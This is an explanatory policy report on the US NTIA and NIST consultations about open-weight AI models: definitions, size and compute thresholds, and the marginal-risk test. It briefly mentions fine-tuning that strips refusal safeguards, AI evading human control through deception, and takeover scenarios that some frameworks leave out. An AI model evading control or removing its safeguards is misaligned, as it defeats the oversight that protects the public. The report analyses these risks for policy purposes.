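# US federal consultations on open model weights: the NTIA inquiry and the NIST misuse guidance, 2024 to 2026

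## The two consultations and who took part

In 2024 two agencies of the US Department of Commerce asked the public how the federal government should handle artificial intelligence (AI) models that anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, devoted its inquiry entirely to open release and collected 332 written comments in the spring. In July it advised the President to monitor such models but not, on the evidence then available, to restrict them. At the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the AI Safety Institute wrote voluntary guidelines on how developers of powerful models should guard against deliberate misuse, and invited comments on two successive drafts. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in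 2025. The guidelines were written for developers in general, and those who publish their models had to work out how much of the advice they could follow.

### What publishing the weights changes

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine the result. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs come closer to what the developer wants. Training is the expensive part, and NTIA (2024) explained when it opened its inquiry that a person who has the weights does not need to train the model from scratch.

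The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers reach the model through an app or an online interface. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for download, with or without the training data and code. By 2024 Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral and others had released models this way, though not always their most advanced ones. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the NTIA report that closed the inquiry, describes three consequences of such a release.

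Anyone can modify the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. This costs far less than training from scratch. A user might fine-tune a model on a language that the developer neglected, but fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. People also get around the safeguards of closed models, with cleverly worded prompts or through fine-tuning services that developers sell, but the developer of a closed model can screen these inputs. NTIA found that these defences do not work reliably once the user holds the weights.

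The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, moderate what they do with it, or take back their copies. A hosting site can remove a file, but people who already have it can pass it on by other means. Mistral, a French company, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

Finally, users can run the model on their own machines or on rented computers. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) shows how ordinary those machines can be in its study of llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023. Meta's own code for its LLaMA models was written for an expensive Nvidia graphics card. Gerganov's program ran them on a normal processor, partly by storing each weight in fewer bits, which loses some precision. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits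 each but only about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which fits in a home computer's memory. Larger models, and those with many users, still tend to run in commercial data centres. When a model runs locally, a hospital or a bank need not send confidential records to the model's developer, but the developer also cannot notice misuse.

### What the President ordered, and when the agencies asked

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In section 4.6, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, to ask companies, academics, civil society and others about the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and about suitable policy. Dual-use foundation models are, roughly,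 large general-purpose models that could do serious damage to security or public safety. The Secretary also had to send the President a report with recommendations.

NTIA announced its request for comment on 21 February 2024 and published it in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, on 26 February. Comments were due on 27 March. The request had nine numbered questions, most with several sub-questions. NTIA asked what "open" and "widely available" should mean, how the risks of published weights compare with those of unpublished ones, what the benefits are, whether anyone can regain control of weights already in circulation, and what role the government should take. Commenters could skip questions and raise others.

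On 5 April, NTIA (2024) reported receiving 332 written comments, and its final report, published on 30 July 2024, gives the same number. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a digest of about thirty submissions, gives 362 without explaining the difference. NTIA also held two public events with policy and technology experts.

NIST released the first draft of its guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), in the same month and took comments until September. It released a second draft on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March.

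Both consultations were held to inform advice or voluntary guidance, not binding rules. When a federal agency makes a binding rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before it settles the final text. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, their study of public comments on federal AI policy. NTIA was gathering material for advice and had not proposed a rule, and neither its request nor its report obliged any company to do anything. NIST did publish a draft text, but developers would be free to ignore it.

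An agency may side with a single well-argued submission against a hundred others, because comments are not votes. Officials seem to read comments with that in mind. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Mass campaigns, in which thousands of people send the same letter, have little measurable influence on final rules.

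### Who wrote in

The model developers who answered NTIA included some that publish their weights and some that keep them private. Meta, which had released its Llama models, asked for common standards of risk assessment and argued that the wide availability of American open models served the national interest. OpenAI, whose leading models were closed, described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were abusing its models, and said it could not have done so if the weights had been public. EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that publishes its models, warned that restrictions would cost a great deal and achieve comparatively little.

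Hugging Face and GitHub, platforms where developers post models and code for others to download, also took part. Hugging Face insisted in its *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) that "open" and "widely available" are distinct terms that need separate definitions. GitHub stressed that most of what people post online stays obscure, so how far a model spreads depends a good deal on the platforms that host it.

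Many trade associations submitted comments, including the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), the US Chamber of Commerce, and BSA, which represents software firms. SIIA's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) gives its membership as roughly 375 companies. A company can comment in its own name and through each association it belongs to, so some interests may appear several times in the docket (the public file of the proceeding).

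The civil liberties and digital rights groups that took part included the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and New America's Open Technology Institute. CDT and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, drafted a joint letter for a wider coalition. These groups also saw risks in openness. EPIC wrote about disinformation and privacy as well as the independent scrutiny that open weights make possible, and the Open Technology Institute (2024) asked for common requirements of responsible development for all models, regardless of how open they are.

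The AI safety groups, which work mainly on the most severe dangers of advanced systems, included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy and The Future Society. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security brought narrower expertise on biological risks, as did Thorn, a child protection nonprofit, on the use of open models to make sexual abuse imagery of children. Thorn said this harm was already occurring.

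Academic submissions came from Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton, and from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Another federal agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sent a response dated May 2024. This was after the deadline and after NTIA had announced its total of 332 comments, so that total does not include CISA's response.

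NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which announced the second draft of the guidance, credited "more than 70" experts from industry, academia and civil society with feedback on the first draft, without naming them. That figure counts experts, so it is not directly comparable with NTIA's count of documents.

### What the comments can and cannot show

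A docket is good evidence of which arguments people made and what they offered in support. It is especially useful where somebody concedes a point against their own side. A company that profits from open models has every reason to praise them and leave out their drawbacks, so its concessions are more informative than its praise. EleutherAI, for instance, told NTIA that the main obstacle for open models was funding, which a few rich backers could withdraw on a whim. The Future Society, which wanted the government to set risk thresholds, warned that overly restrictive policies could concentrate the market and make companies less transparent. These admissions are more credible because of who made them, but neither settles the policy question.

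Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments from 40 federal AI proceedings and found that, in comments of equal length, universities cited about 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups about 2.3 times as many. Over half of the commenters they checked for self-citation had cited their own organisation's work at least once. These patterns are for the whole collection, not any single docket, so they are only a reason to check the footnotes of the NTIA comments.

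The docket is nearly useless for measuring how widely people hold a view. Commenters were people and groups who knew about the request and chose to respond within thirty days. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied with each government's outreach and the design of its consultation. There is also no sensible unit to count, because one comment may come from a single person, a coalition or an association of 375 companies.

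*Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, used two language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, to assess the 332 comments to the NTIA. Both estimated that roughly 80% were broadly in favour of open models, while the author's own impression was nearer 70%. Nobody checked the estimates by hand, and the author had submitted a comment in the same proceeding. The category is also loose, since it includes people who wanted "appropriate safeguards" and people who wanted the most capable models to stay closed at first and open up later. The article is more useful on which groups took which positions. Almost all the organisations that favoured banning or severely restricting open models were nonprofits concerned with AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for restrictions on open competitors, though they might have gained from them.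 No comparable count of the NIST comments seems to exist.

NTIA wrote that commenters "generally agreed" on judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that open release adds beyond what closed models and existing technologies already pose. It quoted seventeen submissions in support, including those of Meta, Mozilla, the Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins centre. These cover a wide range of interests, but they make up about one in twenty comments, and NTIA chose them as examples. NTIA had also suggested the idea itself, since question 2 of its request asked for exactly this comparison. CDO Magazine's *NTIA Seeks Feedback on Risks and Benefits of Open-Weight AI Models* reports that, within weeks of the inquiry opening, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, told a panel that the agency had already learned the importance of marginal risk. The agreement is therefore partly agreement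 with the premise of the question, though it still counts for something because commenters could have rejected that premise.

The comments' influence is harder to establish. NTIA said it had based its report "in large part" on the feedback, and its endnotes quote dozens of submissions, but agencies often cite comments they then reject. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that about two thirds of the citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. They also cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, who found that agencies do respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence. All of this research concerns binding rules and may apply only loosely to an advisory report. *Talking to a Brick Wall*, a study of the exchange between NTIA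 and the public in this inquiry, takes a pessimistic view of the comments' influence.

Some of the most relevant evidence could not be submitted to the docket. NTIA planned to post the comments without change and told people to leave out confidential and proprietary information, which ruled out classified assessments and developers' unpublished safety tests. CSET ran into the same difficulty when it answered NTIA's question about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. It advised that the best way to find out might be to ask the developers directly, though they might be neither willing nor obliged to reply.

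## Which models and releases count

NTIA's inquiry covered "dual-use foundation models" with "widely available" weights. Executive Order 14110 defined a dual-use foundation model in some detail but did not specify when weights become widely available. Commenters pressed NTIA on both terms, and it settled on fairly rough answers.

### The order's definition of a model

A model had to meet all five parts of the definition, which NTIA reproduced in the glossary of its report:

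- Its developer trained it on broad data, not on a narrow collection for one task.
- It "generally uses self-supervision". A self-supervised model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, such as the next word of a sentence, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, which for this purpose are the same thing as weights.
- It is useful in a wide range of contexts.
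- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control through deception. NTIA considered the risk of losing control speculative in 2024 and did not examine it in depth. A model with a dangerous capability met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards meant to keep users from using that capability.

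Only the parameter count is numerical, and it is imprecise. "Tens of billions" would ordinarily mean at least twenty billion, but NTIA set the threshold at ten billion. The clause about dangerous tasks has no measurable threshold. GitHub (2024) asked the government to clarify which tasks and what level of performance it meant. It also argued that nobody can tell whether a model meets the clause by examining the model alone, because performance depends on the tools, safety features and users around it.

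The trade association SIIA focused on the words "easily modified". It read the definition as excluding a very large model if its safeguards make it extremely difficult to adapt for weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control. SIIA had a practical reason to want a narrow reading, since models that met the definition would face government oversight under section 4.2 of the order and possibly export controls. The reading is plausible, but it would have exempted few open-weight models in 2024, because people who held the weights could usually remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

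In practice, NTIA treated a model's size as enough to meet the definition. Its report counts Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, and Mixtral 8x7B as dual-use foundation models. Yet NTIA also wrote that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. The two models may have qualified because of their cyber capabilities, or because they could be modified to perform dangerous tasks, but NTIA did not apply the clause on dangerous tasks to either of them.

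### When weights are "widely available"

NTIA acknowledged in the Federal Register notice that "open" and "wide availability" had no settled meaning. It asked whether to define wide availability by the level of distribution, and suggested 10,000 recipients, a million recipients and open publication as possible cutoffs.

GitHub, SIIA and Hugging Face declined to pick a number. Hugging Face (2024) cared more about breadth of access, meaning the variety of people who can examine a model. An independent body could vet researchers and give the weights only to those with a sound project, which would bring in many kinds of expertise while keeping the number of copies small. Hugging Face noted that a download is of little use to someone without suitable computers or skills, whereas a hosted service can bring a model with secret weights to far more people. On its own platform, however, the company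 requires documentation for anything with more than 10,000 downloads.

GitHub called weights "available" once the public has direct access to them, but "widely available" only once people have discovered them. To judge wide availability, it suggested looking at links on social media, popular applications that include the model, and software projects that depend on it. It doubted that any single metric could combine these. GitHub also grouped potential misusers by skill. It said few people can fine-tune a model, more have the programming skills to run one, and far more can use a finished app. It concluded that easy-to-use apps deserve close scrutiny, especially those that generate deepfakes.

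This is a better account of how models spread than a count of recipients, but it has the same weakness when regulators use it as a test. Nobody can measure discovery until the weights are released, and by then a restriction can do much less. The initial number of recipients can also be misleading. Meta gave the weights of its original LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and they soon leaked online. Measures of distribution would help an agency choose which published models to watch, but not decide whether a developer should publish a model.

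Many commenters objected to sorting models into open and closed at all. NTIA quoted Google, Intel, SIIA, the Future of Life Institute and others who described a gradient or spectrum of openness. These organisations wanted quite different policies, so the agreement is worth something, although NTIA had already written of "gradients" in its request. SIIA borrowed a scale from researchers at Stanford that runs through seven levels:

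1. No outside access.
2. Access to a model that the developer hosts.
3. Access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model inputs.
4. Fine-tuning through an API.
5. Public weights.
6. Public weights, data and code, with restrictions on use.
7. Public weights, data and code, without restrictions.

Real models are hard to place on such a scale. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, sorted a few well-known models into four categories as an illustration. They put Mixtral and LLaMA together in the most open category, and said the difficulty of comparing even these two showed why regulation should not depend on such differences. They put xAI's Grok among the models without published weights, but xAI had released the weights by torrent that same month, as Hugging Face mentioned in its own comment.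 The error somewhat supports their argument and the institute's call for common rules.

The gradient is useful for judging what outsiders can learn from a release. A researcher studying why a model is biased, for example, gets further with the training data than with the weights alone. For misuse, the step that lets strangers copy the weights matters much more than the others. A licence that forbids harmful uses does not physically prevent them, and NTIA noted that such terms can be hard to enforce. NTIA's background chapter described openness as a spectrum, but its definition counts weights as widely available if the developer has released them to the public, by download or otherwise. That amounts to the "open publication" option from NTIA's own question, with no minimum number of recipients.

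The wording could also have legal effects. GitHub asked NTIA to agree on definitions with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that administers export controls. Export rules treat "published" material differently, and GitHub wanted to ensure that open models would count as published and not come under the controls by accident.

### Whether size is a good test

NTIA's own examples show that parameter count can be a poor way to sort models. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, has 8 billion parameters and falls below the line, while Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many and falls above it. Yet NTIA reports that the smaller model did better on a number of benchmarks. NTIA based this on a developer's blog post rather than its own tests.

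Much of the explanation lies in the training data. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion. A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed for training at six operations per parameter per token:

- Llama 2 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 operations
- Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 operations

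The two models are on opposite sides of the parameter line, but Meta used about the same amount of computation to train each.

The order also set a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Secretary of Commerce could change. Both Llama models used less than a hundredth of that. NTIA asked commenters whether the threshold would remain useful in the long term, particularly for open weights. Hugging Face answered that no single variable reliably shows what a model can do, and that developers will adapt to any threshold. It preferred to start by having developers voluntarily report which repeatable tests they had run. SIIA also opposed sorting models in advance by fixed characteristics such as training operations, and wanted each model's risks assessed instead. GitHub's answer to this group of questions did not address the threshold.

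Size is an even worse criterion for models that do not produce text. Stable Diffusion XL, the largest version of a popular open image generator at the time, has about 3 billion parameters, and the earlier version 1.5 has only 860 million. People were already using such models to make sexual abuse imagery. In July 2024, NTIA knew of no open text-to-image model above 10 billion parameters. Evo, an open model for biological design, has about 7 billion. NTIA discussed these models anyway, so some of the clearest harms in its report came from models outside the definition. Lowering the cutoff would not solve the problem, because a cutoff of 500 million parameters would cover Stable Diffusion 1.5 but also a great many harmless models.

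Technical progress makes any fixed threshold harder to defend. NTIA pointed out in an endnote that if developers need fewer parameters or less computation to reach a dangerous capability, the government may have to lower its threshold. It also noted a reason to cover fewer models: if training becomes cheap, so many people may be able to do it that the government cannot enforce a broad rule. NTIA cited an estimate from the former head of the AI company Mosaic that the cost of training a model of given ability falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.6 million in three years and less than $100,000 in five.

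There is still a good case for counting operations, because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, when there is no model to test. SIIA's risk assessments would probably be more accurate, but someone would first have to decide which of the many thousands of models to assess. NTIA accepted numerical measures as a rough first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

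### NTIA's ten factors

For the closer look, NTIA listed ten factors that officials and researchers should take into account. Parameter count is itself the first of these, so there are really nine additions. NTIA gave no cutoffs and wrote that the importance of each factor would depend on the situation. It also did not work out which of them a regulator could measure while there was still time to stop a release. The prospects are roughly these:

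| Factor | Could a regulator measure it before release? |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Yes, from the developer's records |
| Computing resources for training | Yes, from the developer's records |
| Training data | Size, yes; quality and difficulty of reproduction require judgement |
| Architecture and training methods | Yes, if the developer discloses them, but their effect on risk is hard to infer |
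| Versatility | Partly, with tests on many kinds of task |
| Potential risks (specific harmful uses) | Partly, for uses that experts have thought of |
| Access and adoption | No, only a forecast |
| Emergence (abilities that nobody explicitly trained) | Partly, but testers can easily miss them |
| Evaluated capabilities | Yes, with tests of the finished model |
| Types of information, such as text, images or genetic data | Yes, from the model's design |

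The factors that are easiest to measure mostly describe how the developer built the model and give little direct evidence about harm. Evaluated capabilities come closest to the order's definition, which concerned performance on dangerous tasks. However, a test before release covers only the model as it stands that day. Users can later fine-tune it or connect it to search engines and other software, and GitHub cited research showing that such additions can considerably improve a model's abilities without extensive retraining. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a closed one, whose developer can limit what users add.

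The tests were also immature. Hugging Face wrote that the scientific understanding of these models and the methods of evaluating them were not yet robust enough to play a major role in governance. GitHub complained that leading developers had published some of their tests, but not the ones they relied on to argue that open models might need restrictions. Other researchers could not check those results or run the same tests on open models.

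California's legislature later chose the simpler approach. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act has no parameter threshold and no separate category for open-weight models. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy, so the term covers downloads as well as hosted services. Openness matters mainly in the security rules, which require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. Lawmakers also expected the compute threshold to become outdated, and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update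 the definitions.

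## Marginal risk as the test for intervention

Officials cannot tell from a model's size, such as 70 billion parameters, whether publishing its weights would make anybody less safe. Much of the argument in NTIA's inquiry was therefore about marginal risk, the part of the danger that open release adds. If an open chatbot explains how to pick a lock, for example, a burglar could have learned the same thing from a closed chatbot or a library book. The marginal risk depends on what one compares the release with, and people who all endorsed the idea had different comparisons in mind.

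### The framework behind the test

The idea reached the debate on open models through researchers at Stanford and Princeton. They set it out in a Stanford policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. In February 2024, a month before NTIA's deadline, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a method. They borrowed from threat modelling, a practice in computer security in which analysts specify an attacker and work out what that attacker could do. Their method has six steps:

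1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it, their resources and how they would go about it.
2. Establish how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing abuse imagery.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences. A model that repeats what Wikipedia already explains adds little.
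5. Estimate how hard it would be to defend against anything new. Defences can improve too, sometimes with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed two harms as examples and reached opposite results. The first was the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers have long had tools for this, some of them free, and defenders can run the same tools on their own systems first. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models, and they rated the marginal risk as low. The second was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no expertise can then use it on an ordinary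 laptop. The researchers found a considerable marginal risk in this case and no easy defence. So the method does not always favour openness, although several of the researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" also checks seven earlier studies of misuse against its six steps for assessing marginal risk, and finds six of the studies incomplete. It does not call those six wrong, but argues that an incomplete study cannot by itself show that open models increase the risk to society.

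Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method has limits. It covers deliberate misuse but not scenarios in which AI systems take over, and it cannot account for unforeseen harms. It also cannot settle on its own whether a developer should release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the benefits of release against the risks. Some commenters later drew conclusions about release from marginal risk anyway.

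### NTIA's three conditions

NTIA adopted much the same definition and applied it to benefits as well. It then set three conditions for a risk or benefit to count as marginal:

- It differs in magnitude between dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and such models without them. A risk that arises equally from both does not count.
- It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for technologies other than AI, and greater than for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A risk that people face equally from search engines does not count.
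- It arises from models whose weights will become widely available in the future, over and above models whose weights already are.

This is a stricter test than the one in the academic paper. Kapoor and colleagues wrote of closed models "or" existing technologies, which lets the analyst pick the relevant comparison, whereas NTIA required a risk to pass every comparison. Suppose one could put a number on how much harm people can do with each kind of tool. Let N be the figure for the new open model, C for closed models, T for other technologies and smaller models, and W for weights already in circulation. Roughly speaking, the marginal risk is then

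N − max(C, T, W).

Adding another item to the brackets can only lower the result or leave it unchanged, so each extra comparison makes it harder to find a marginal risk.

The marginal test also applies to benefits. CDT (2024) praised two models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, and Alpaca 7B, which its developers trained for under $600. If small models already provide a benefit, then on a strict reading it is not a marginal benefit of large ones. This reading removes a good part of the case for openness and some of the case against it.

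NTIA qualified the test in two ways. It wrote that the comparison with weights already released matters most for policies that would restrict release, since a restriction cannot recall copies people already have. It also warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. NTIA wanted the test to prevent rules that treat open models more harshly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. People who cite marginal risk often confuse this question of fairness between kinds of technology with the separate question of whether the danger is tolerable at all.

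### Phishing text and abuse imagery

NTIA did not apply its conditions to particular harms one by one. Applying them to two harms shows where the test works well and where it fails.

A phishing message tricks the recipient into giving away a password or another secret. NTIA thought help with phishing and similar deception might be the most significant cyber risk that open weights add in the near term. The added risk over closed models is probably real but modest. A fraudster can ask a closed model for a polite email about an unpaid invoice, and the developer may not recognise the request as criminal. But the developer can notice an account that asks for thousands of such emails, which nobody can do when the model runs on the fraudster's own computer.

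The case for intervention is weaker when open models are compared with older technology and smaller models. People already write phishing emails by hand, and Kapoor and colleagues noted that filters can detect them whether a human or a machine wrote the text. According to CDT, WormGPT, a tool for cyberattackers, is based on GPT-J, which has only about 6 billion parameters. Criminals who want a larger model can use Llama 2 70B or Mixtral, and restricting the next model would not change that. Ordinary phishing text therefore fails at least one of NTIA's conditions and probably two. A future model might meet them if it could research a target and keep up a convincing correspondence for weeks.

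NTIA concluded that open models had increased the marginal risk of sexual abuse imagery of children and of intimate images made without consent, compared with both closed models and existing technologies. Both comparisons seem right. Someone used a closed model to make the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024, but Microsoft could then tighten the filters on its image generator, as CDT reported. Nobody can do this for copies of an open model. Realistic images also used to take considerable skill and time to make with editing software.

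However, people make this imagery with models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is far below NTIA's size cutoff. If small models already produce the harm, it is hard to see how the harm could be greater with large ones, and NTIA offered no evidence that it was. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from models outside its scope. In its conclusion about the imagery, it mentioned closed models and existing technologies but not the comparison with smaller models. The comparison with weights already released also raises a problem, because a restriction on future image generators would leave Stable Diffusion 1.5 in circulation.

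NTIA was right to count the harm, so the test is at fault. The condition on size combines the question of whether publishing weights contributes to a harm with the question of whether restricting large models would reduce it. Publishing weights plainly contributes to abuse imagery, but restricting large models may well not reduce it. CDT had the second question in mind when it asked for a comparison with smaller models, whose spread it considered much harder or even impossible to control. This is a good reason not to expect much from a ban on large models, but it doesn't make the harm less serious or rule out other remedies. Kapoor and colleagues, for instance, thought it feasible to crack down on models specially adapted to make such images, and on distribution of the images themselves.

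### What the agreement covered

The seventeen submissions that NTIA quoted as evidence of general agreement, all in endnote 30 of its report, also include ones from Microsoft, the software company Databricks, the advocacy group Public Knowledge and the Partnership on AI, whose members come from industry and civil society. At least five of the seventeen had ties to the Kapoor paper. Employees of Meta, GitHub, CDT and a Mozilla company were among its 25 authors, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The comment from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, came from the same circle of researchers and gave NTIA a nearly identical definition. The comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) is stronger evidence of agreement, because the center had no author on the paper and had strong professional reasons to worry about open models, yet still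 accepted the comparison.

The commenters cited in the same endnote shared the idea of marginal risk but drew quite different conclusions from it. Databricks argued that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh their marginal risks, so developers should be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level", meaning models as capable as any in existence. GitHub said the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. BSA, the software trade association, wanted specific policies considered only as people came to understand the marginal risk better. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted the government to direct agencies to assess marginal risk, fund research on it, and consider it when buying technology. The Johns Hopkins centre accepted the test but pointed out that others had fine-tuned Evo, a biological model, on data about viruses within a month of its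 release.

Databricks went furthest. Its conclusion depends on weighing benefits against risks, which Kapoor and colleagues had said their framework could not do. The conclusion also applies a judgement about existing models to frontier models, where the comparison is least favourable to release. If an open model can do something dangerous that no other available tool can, all of the risk from that capability is marginal risk.

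Commenters outside the endnote held an even wider range of views. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, agreed that NTIA should consider relative as well as absolute risk, and wanted oversight to focus on cases where open models significantly improve performance on tasks that threaten security. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) called for better forecasts and for measures to stop the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Both positions are consistent with the idea of marginal risk.

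In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge openness by its marginal risk. It left open which baseline to use, how large an increase in risk would justify intervention, and who should supply the evidence. Some commenters later urged NIST to adopt the same test in its misuse guidance, but this did not resolve the disagreement over those points.

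### A baseline that keeps rising

Each new set of weights becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose officials will act only if a release raises some risk by at least 10 per cent, and each release raises it by 3 per cent over the last. After 24 releases the risk will have doubled, even though no single release reached the threshold for action.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against justifying each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one. It calls this "a slippery slope" and says that using existing models as the baseline could let the total risk grow exponentially. The essay *marginal risk is bs*, from the newsletter The Real AI, adds that developers can pass such a test by taking smaller steps. Competition makes the problem worse. If ten companies each add 1 per cent to the risk in a month, the total rises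 by about 10 per cent, though each company can call its own contribution small.

A reader of the essay gave an example that shows how misleading a small marginal figure can be. Imagine several companies, each with an 80 per cent chance of building a system capable of killing everyone and, if it does, only a 10 per cent chance of having made the system safe. The first company to succeed determines the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is then:

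- One company: 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%
- Two companies: (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%
- Three companies: (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 ≈ 89.3%

The third company adds less than three percentage points to an already terrible situation, so it can truthfully call its marginal risk small, even though it is just as reckless as the first. The reader offered this as a correction to the essay, which had assumed that one developer's marginal risk would be between a third and a tenth of the total, and the author accepted it. I think the correction strengthens the objection, because it shows that the marginal figure depends heavily on who arrives first.

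The obvious remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applies. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a fixed baseline. Its analysts first estimate how likely a harm is without language models, from historical frequencies and expert judgement, and then estimate how much the models add.

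A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it measures how much more dangerous AI has made the world, but not how much stopping one particular release would help. If nine equally capable models are already in circulation, banning a tenth protects almost nobody, however far all ten exceed the technology of 2023. NTIA's conditions supply only the moving baseline, which an agency needs to decide on a single restriction. The agency would also need a fixed baseline to decide when the overall danger has become too great.

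Companies now apply similar reasoning to their own safeguards, so the problem is no longer hypothetical. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) looked at the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, indicated that they might take competitors' models into account. OpenAI, for example, may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It promises to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

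Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible approach in general, and easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. They object to using competitors as the baseline, because a company can misjudge a rival's model or safeguards, and some harms grow with the number of users even if each model is no worse than the last. Under the AI companies' version of marginal risk, the weakest competitor can set the standard. Williams and colleagues note that European transport regulators also use a relative standard, but require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones.

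Open weights could make this kind of erosion worse. Microsoft's framework compares its models with tools that include current open-weight models, and Google DeepMind may adjust its security if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities. Supporters of open release compare open models with closed ones. If each side uses the other's models as its baseline, both can lower their standards step by step without either appearing to add much risk.

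### Models that nobody has released yet

Researchers mostly study models that have already been released. NTIA admitted that its evidence therefore provided relatively little information about future open models, and that proof of a serious risk might come only after the weights were released. This makes the marginal risk test weakest before release, when a restriction would be most useful.

NTIA proposed looking at closed models first because it considers their capabilities good indicators of what open models will later be able to do. It said the government should encourage audits of the most advanced closed models and, where it has the authority, require them. These audits give officials some warning but do not measure marginal risk. Once a closed model can do something dangerous, an open model with the same ability adds risk only to the extent that the closed model's safeguards work.

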